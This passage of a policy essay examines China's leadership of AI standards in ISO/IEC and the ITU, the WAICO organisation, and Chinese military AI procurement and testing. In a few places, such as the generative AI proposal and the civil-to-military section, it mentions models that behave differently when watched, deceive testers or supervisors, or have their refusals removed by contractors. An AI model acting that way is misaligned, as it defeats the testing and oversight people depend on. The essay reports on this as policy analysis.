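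The Chinese report *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang, 2026) specifies that the count of 78 covers ISO and IEC standards, which leaves out the ITU's. The official it quotes used the verb *yanzhi* ("develop"), which does not imply that a standard is finished. One of his examples, on using AI to run smart cities, had only just become an approved project, according to ITHome's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案*. Another, the first part of a series on predicting when industrial machines will need repair, had been published. He apparently gave no total for published standards.

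SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) is a better check because it lists the documents that Chinese experts had led in SC 42 by December 2025. European standards bodies and the European Commission fund the SESEC project to follow Chinese standards work.

| Subject of Chinese-led work in SC 42 | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and risk | 1 | 1 |
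| Data quality | 1 | 0 |
| Measuring a model's performance | 1 | 1 |
| Organising knowledge for AI | 1 | 1 |
| Computing methods, hardware and model descriptions | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** |

These 11 are far fewer than the 29 general standards the regulator claimed eleven months later. New projects may explain part of the difference, and the regulator probably also counted standards from other committees, such as those on user interfaces and security.

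Only two of the 11 are mainly about safety. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, describes how a person or another system can take over from an automated AI system and hand control back. The other is the generative AI proposal. Data quality affects safety too, but a developer could have excellent training data and still release a model that helps with cyberattacks.

No other country appears to publish a count on the same basis, so China's 78 can't be ranked. SC 42 had published more than 30 documents by the end of 2025, and China led less than a fifth of them. That is a large share for one country on a committee whose April 2026 meeting drew delegates from more than 35 countries, but it is well short of control. Small countries can also lead projects. Singapore is leading ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and deliberate attacks, according to InDiplomacy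 (2026). That proposal is closer to what a frontier safety standard would need than most of the Chinese list.

AI is also a small part of China's work on international standards. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported a Chinese claim that the country had developed 214 international standards in all fields between January and August 2026 and proposed 288 more.

### How much influence this brings

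Washington has worried about Chinese influence in standards bodies more than the Americans who work in them have. When NIST asked for views on the subject, most of the companies and standards organisations that replied did not think China was bending the rules to its advantage, according to a 2023 Carnegie study by Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise. Some of them sell a great deal in China, so they had reason to be tactful. But Exovera's study for Congress also found the effect of China's strategy unclear.

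Chinese experts lead SC 42's working groups on data and on computational methods. The regulator counts 155 Chinese registrations spread across all of the committee's working groups, though one person can register several times. This participation gives China early notice of every project and a chance to object, but China still has only one vote.

The warnings about the ITU are more serious. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they have few experts to write their own. An ITU standard describing what a surveillance system should do can therefore shape what a city buys, and the companies that wrote it already make such systems. Human rights groups and European data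 protection authorities have little say in the ITU's study groups. The ITU's refusal to take up New IP shows that a Chinese proposal can fail when enough governments object, but a camera specification attracts much less attention than a new internet protocol.

Chinese-led standards have also reached Europe. Chinese state television reported in November 2026 that European bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, on managing the quality of training data, and that more than 30 countries would use it as a reference for checking AI systems. ITHome's *中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* repeats the claim. The figure probably reflects a single decision, because when the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopt a text, their members in 34 countries must all publish it as a national standard. Even so, some European companies may now organise their data according to a Chinese-led standard,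 and no European government seems to have objected.

### Standards that travel with products

Chinese companies can also set de facto standards abroad without going through a standards committee. Zhu describes how this works within China, where the government picked 23 leading companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, to run open platforms that give smaller firms data, software and computing power. The smaller firms build on these platforms and gradually come to depend on them.

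Open weights could have a similar effect in other countries, though they have spread Chinese models faster than Chinese specifications. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi builds a Swahili customer-service tool on Alibaba's Qwen. It adapts its prompts, training data and tests to that model and inherits whatever safeguards Alibaba did or didn't build in. If many African start-ups do the same, Alibaba's choices become the regional default. But the dependence is fairly weak. To make switching easy, Alibaba and DeepSeek both let customers send requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, and the start-up could leave Qwen just as easily.

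Infrastructure binds customers to a supplier more firmly. A city that has bought cameras, databases and control-room software from one supplier will need compatible parts for years, and a data centre full of Huawei chips needs software that runs on them. Exovera expected China to keep gaining influence over such de facto standards.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could help connect these exports to Chinese rules. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Arab48 lists 12 Asian and 10 African members, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The United States did not join. Under the agreement, WAICO is meant to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global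 intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO appeals to poorer countries because it could give them more say over AI. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation "needs a seat at the table". A study by a Chinese government think tank, summarised in SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*, had already identified the Global South's limited participation as one of four main obstacles to AI standards. WAICO does not appear to have issued any technical standards, and it is still unclear whether it will write its own or only promote those that others write.

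If WAICO's members agreed to accept Chinese safety tests, Chinese developers could sell to them without meeting any stricter Western standard, much as COMAC sells its smaller jet to airlines in Laos and Vietnam. Access to Western markets would then be a weaker incentive to meet Western standards. The same agreement could raise safety if the Chinese tests were demanding, since many members have no tests of their own. But China is the only member with a leading frontier laboratory, so the pressure for demanding tests would have to come mostly from China.

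### Whether China follows what it writes

A state that helps to write a standard might feel bound by it, because its experts understand the text, its companies have already accepted the compromises, and ignoring the standard would be embarrassing. But helping to write a standard also gives a state its best chance to keep it weak.

The generative AI proposal is a good test because Chinese experts lead the international project and some of them are also drafting a national standard on the same subject. ISO's outline of the guidance is better than a sceptic might expect. It covers chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, malware, manipulation of users, "uncontrollable model autonomy", and models that behave differently when people are watching.

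Some of this came from the United States. The outline refers to "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", the name of a risk category in NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI. It also mentions emotional entanglement between people and "GAI systems", another NIST phrase, although it writes "generative AI" everywhere else. The drafters almost certainly drew on NIST's text. An American list of dangers therefore became part of an international project led by an Alibaba employee, without pressure from Washington.

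The outline contains less about what developers must do. It includes an instruction to "fully consider" various dangers, but its list of contents has no capability threshold at which developers should stop. The sections on treating risks and on safeguards share one page with more than a dozen other headings, so they were evidently still unwritten. That is normal for an outline, and experts from other countries may since have added stronger content.

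One passage does seem to suit the outline's author, Alibaba. The outline argues that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model, and that the companies providing the platform or service should manage them instead. This is reasonable for a chatbot, whose operator can block an account. For a model with open weights, such as many of Alibaba's, it shifts responsibility from the developer to anyone who runs a copy. But Alibaba would still have some of this responsibility because it also operates large cloud services, and Western companies that release open weights would probably welcome the same wording.

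The national draft shows that China intends to bind itself only loosely to the international standard. At the December 2025 meeting that SESEC attended, the Alibaba Cloud expert presenting the draft said that the drafters would borrow the international framework but that its technical specifications were unlikely to work directly in China. They planned changes so substantial that the result would not count as an adoption of the international text, even a modified one. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard before ISO and IEC had finished.

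The drafters may have an innocent reason to depart from the international standard, since Chinese law already imposes its own content rules on chatbots and a national standard has to fit them. The Chinese version could also turn out stricter, because China's existing test for chatbots has pass marks and the international document offers only guidance. Still, the drafters were planning to depart from the international standard before its wording was final, even though their own colleagues were leading it.

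GB/T 46347-2025, a Chinese standard on managing AI risk, follows the general process in an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, but adds its own method of grading risks. CESI's Yang Lei told the December meeting that China used to take its testing methods from abroad and is moving towards a "closed loop" in which it develops chips, models and tests at home. His committee also wants other countries to adopt Chinese benchmarks.

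Leading the work on a standard does not seem to make China more likely to adopt it, either. By July 2025 the Chinese committee reported adopting two SC 42 standards, on terminology and management systems, and neither was on the list of standards China led. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the Chinese-led document on keeping AI systems under control, had apparently not become a Chinese national standard. China may not have needed to adopt some of the other standards it led because it already had its own. For example, it published a national standard on knowledge graphs in 2022, two years before the international document on knowledge engineering.

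On the text test, the proposal has brought foreign ideas about dangerous capabilities into Chinese drafting, and China's leading role in the proposal probably made those ideas easier to accept. It has no legal force in China yet and no visible effect on developers. The regulator still called the international document a proposal in November 2026, two months before its target date. Its effect will depend largely on which parts the national version keeps. Chinese regulators could easily keep the clause on respecting "mainstream social values", because developers already test for that. A clause on models that deceive their supervisors would require a new kind of test, and someone in China would have to decide what counts as failing it.

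## Military and state-directed AI

Chinese AI rules apply mainly to companies that serve the public. A sceptic would be partly right to argue that the most dangerous AI will come from programmes the Chinese state runs for itself, and that these will ignore any standard that hinders them. But the state runs less of Chinese AI than the sceptic assumes, and the armed forces have their own reasons to test what they buy.

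### How much of Chinese AI the state runs

Private companies build the leading Chinese models and pay for much of the work themselves. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed DeepSeek's early models. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about six times the 60 billion yuan in the national AI fund that Beijing had set up the month before. This comparison understates the state's contribution, which also includes local subsidies, cheap computing power and its chip fund.

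Zhipu has closer ties to the state. Investment companies backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into it in March 2025. In January 2025, the US government had restricted exports to Zhipu because it said the company's research supported China's military modernisation, a claim Zhipu disputed.

Beijing can influence a company without owning much of it. A state-linked investor holds 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board, and a 2017 law requires all Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. But official guidance doesn't always succeed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei chips, but that it went back to Nvidia chips for training after repeated failures.

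State laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory do serious research and release their own models, but the Chinese models closest to the American frontier come from companies.

The best public evidence on military AI comes from the contracts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two of these contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. One private supplier, JOUAV, sells vertical-takeoff drones and AI software that combines data from thermal sensors, according to Defense One (2025).

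State bodies still dominate among the biggest winners. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, led by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). McFaul and colleagues may also have overestimated the private share, because they relied on companies' own disclosures and expect that many companies have hidden or informal links to the state.

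The contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while Alibaba's planned spending averages more than $17 billion a year. The data exclude classified contracts, so outsiders cannot know how much the PLA spends in total, but the public contracts could not pay for a frontier model. They seem more consistent with adapting models that others have trained.

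### Where civil rules stop

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or private companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU governments insisted on this exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to them. A product sold for both civilian and military use must still comply with the Act, as must a military system that someone later uses for civilian work.

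China reaches much the same result by limiting its rules to services for the public, which leaves out a planning tool on a closed military network. China also writes military standards separately, under rules that the 2017 Standardization Law has the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, make. These standards are labeled GJB instead of GB. A safety test could therefore become mandatory for every chatbot in China without applying to weapons.

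State laboratories may have to submit some projects to an ethics review even if they never release the model. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* describes draft measures for universities, research institutions, companies and other organisations that develop AI. This list doesn't mention the armed forces. Reviewers would look at a project's algorithms, data, testing and expected uses.

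| Programme | Chinese rules for public AI services | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Private company's chatbot for the Chinese public | Apply | Applies only if the company also offers it in the EU |
| Open weights from a private company | Apply to whoever runs a public service with them | Applies if the developer makes the model available in the EU |
| State laboratory's unreleased model | Do not apply | Does not apply |
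| System built only for the PLA | Do not apply | Does not apply |

### How a civilian model enters military use

A model can easily move from the second row to the fourth. Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights. A defence contractor downloads them, copies them to an offline network, and trains the model further on military documents. It then connects the model to maps and sensor reports and delivers the result to a PLA unit. The company in Hangzhou may never find out. Neither the Chinese nor the European rules apply to the contractor's work, because it offers nothing to the Chinese public and sells nothing in Europe.

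In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not control a copy in Beijing. DeepSeek's licence for some earlier models also banned military use, but the company released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such ban.

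Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 PLA requests to companies for AI and related technology. They found evidence that the PLA was using Chinese language models trained on American chips. One request was for a system combining several large models to analyse video, images, speech and text from news and government sources. Another was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many of the projects had small budgets and had to be finished in three to six months, which suggests they were experiments more than finished weapons.

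Procurement requests show what the PLA wants to buy, which may differ from what its units use. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* still described the PLA's choice of models as unclear.

Civil standards could affect these systems indirectly, because a military version of a civilian model keeps much of the original. If a developer finds that its model deceives testers and corrects this before release, the PLA may get a more honest model too. But the contractor's extra training could undo the correction, and the developer's test results would no longer describe the altered model. The model's refusals are even less likely to survive, because a contractor that wants help planning an attack has a strong reason to remove them.

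### What governments have accepted for military AI

Governments have written separate texts for military AI, none of them legally binding. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it say they will test military AI rigorously across its intended uses, train the people who operate it, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early version called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out.

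The other main series of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
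| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Trump–Xi understanding, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Announced by Bessent | Not mentioned in official accounts |

The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed its 20 principles, compared with about 60 at each earlier summit. China endorsed the first, very general text in 2023, although the article implies that it stayed out then too. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies also deterred some. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced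 a "prisoner's dilemma" over such limits.

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on a narrow point. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) notes that an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's account, so both governments were on record.

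Two months before the Lima statement, China declined to endorse a broader version in the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. That could include software used to warn a president of incoming missiles. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader could comply with it while personally ordering a nuclear strike based on an AI system's false warning.

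The Lima promise probably changed little, since neither government was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. It was also easy to make, because a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on the country that launched, so each side benefits from its own restraint whatever the other does. Each side has much less reason to restrain its drone swarms unilaterally, since the side that waits for a person to approve each target may lose.

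The understanding from Shenzhen is broader and much vaguer. After the meeting on 19 November 2026, Bessent gave two versions of it in the same interview. According to The Straits Times, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and the drones then chose their own targets, this would satisfy the second version but not the first.

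VOA reports that no written statement includes either version. In Global Times' account, Xi's call for human control of AI didn't mention the armed forces. The declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued the same day doesn't mention AI, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but China has not publicly committed to it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and they could still include the commitment there.

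Even a written agreement would be hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a computer chose the target, and a software update could quickly remove the officer's role.

### Secrecy and speed, or weapons that work

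One can argue that outside standards are irrelevant to the PLA because civilian law exempts military AI, foreigners can't inspect it, and a commander who skips a slow test may get the weapon first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. Any rule that adds delay reduces that advantage.

The PLA's doubts about its own officers could further weaken human oversight of military AI. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the American research institute NBR, suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, Chinese leaders might turn to AI in command to guard against disloyalty. An army that adopts AI because it distrusts its officers'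 judgement is unlikely to encourage them to overrule the AI. Officers would still be involved, but they would mostly approve what the AI recommends.

The opposing argument is that no military wants a weapon that fails. A drone that mistakes a friendly ship for an enemy one, or a decision aid that reports an attack that isn't happening, harms its owner first. China limited vehicle exhaust out of the same kind of self-interest, which doesn't depend on trusting other countries.

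*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that Chinese experts worried that the PLA's standards and testing were not robust enough. Many of them favoured trustworthy AI in military systems, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways*. CSET researcher Sam Bresnick told Lawfare that many Americans expect China to cut corners on testing because it is trying to catch up, and he spent about six months reading Chinese journal articles to find out whether this was true. The views experts express in journals may not reflect what commanders do, but experts who complain about weak testing may at least be interested in better methods.

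I think the second argument is right about a limited set of dangers. Commanders have good reason to care about false alarms, friendly fire and systems that stop obeying orders, but not about harm to the enemy or to foreign civilians. Probasco and colleagues found requests for deepfake technology, and better testing would only make the deepfakes more convincing. A unit that carries out cyberattacks would have no use for a foreign test of whether a model refuses to help with them, except perhaps to measure its own progress.

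Time pressure also weakens a military's own incentive to make its AI reliable. A commander who thinks war is close, whether Chinese or American, may prefer an unreliable system now to a reliable one in two years.

### Copied tests and the limits of the public record

The PLA has copied American testing methods before. Its reliability standard GJB 899A, issued in 2009, covers how to test whether equipment fails too often. The summary in Code of China's *GJB899A 2009* (2009) states that the drafters changed parts of an older version to follow MIL-HDBK-781A, a US military handbook. The method was public and evidently useful, and the drafters followed it without a treaty requiring them to or American inspectors checking.

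Suppose an army wants a test to show with 90% confidence that a radio runs for at least 100 hours on average between failures. If failures come at random and at a steady rate, a radio that averages exactly 100 hours has a probability of e^(−t/100) of lasting t hours without one. That probability falls to 10% at about 230 hours, so a 230-hour test with no failures is enough.

The old formula for how much testing is enough only works if failures are random and occur at a steady rate, which isn't true of AI. Software that identifies tanks may work perfectly for 230 hours and then fail every time once the enemy changes its camouflage. Testers would need to try many conditions and imitate a clever opponent, and they couldn't use the formula to decide when they had tried enough.

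CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes an unofficial dialogue in which American, Chinese and other experts looked for common ground on testing weapons that rely heavily on AI. An undated text that may come from the same talks, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, recommends test conditions as close as possible to those in which the system will operate. Synthetic data can fill the gaps when real military data is scarce. The Beijing buses show why realistic test conditions matter, since they passed an engine test that didn't resemble Beijing traffic. The American and Chinese militaries could each follow such advice without revealing anything about their weapons to the other.

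There are signs that Chinese organisations are writing standards of their own:

- Xu (2020), in *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry*, proposed a whole system of standards for AI weapons. Xu worked at the standards centre of CETC, the state group that later won the most contracts in the PLA data.
- The Central Military Commission's equipment department issued general rules for accepting military equipment, *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023). They replaced two standards from 2006 and are not specific to AI.
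- The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, published *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) in September 2025. In the same month it issued a standard on verification testing for unmanned systems that work together, and in November it added others on functional safety and testability.

The CICC documents come closest to what a military buyer of AI would need, but they are voluntary standards from a society, and there is no public evidence that the PLA requires them. No published GJB standard appears to deal specifically with testing AI. A secret one may exist, and it may borrow from foreign work, as GJB 899A did. Outsiders would probably learn of it only if a PLA purchasing document cited it, and those documents are getting harder to find. Probasco and colleagues note that the purchasing requests they studied are no longer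 online.
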